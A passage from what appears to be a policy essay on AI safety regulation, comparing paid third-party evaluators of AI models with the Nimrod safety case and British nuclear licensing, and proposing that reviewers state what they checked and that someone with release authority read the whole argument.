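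The organisations behind the Nimrod's safety case relied on one another in a similar way. Payment can make the problem worse. Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors whom companies choose and pay probably have a reason to be a little more lenient than government inspectors. The government then has to judge whether the company followed the rules and, if it didn't, whether the auditor should have noticed.

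Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would prevent the most obvious abuse, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to please the developer. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on the industry.

British nuclear law deals with part of the problem by keeping the licence holder responsible for safety regardless of what ONR has approved. ONR also expects the company to employ enough experts to understand what it buys from designers and contractors. An AI law could similarly require every reviewer to state what they checked themselves and what they accepted from others. Someone with the authority to refuse release would also have to read the whole argument first, because otherwise nobody may be responsible for a danger that no single review covers. Under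 the state laws, the only person with that authority works for the developer.
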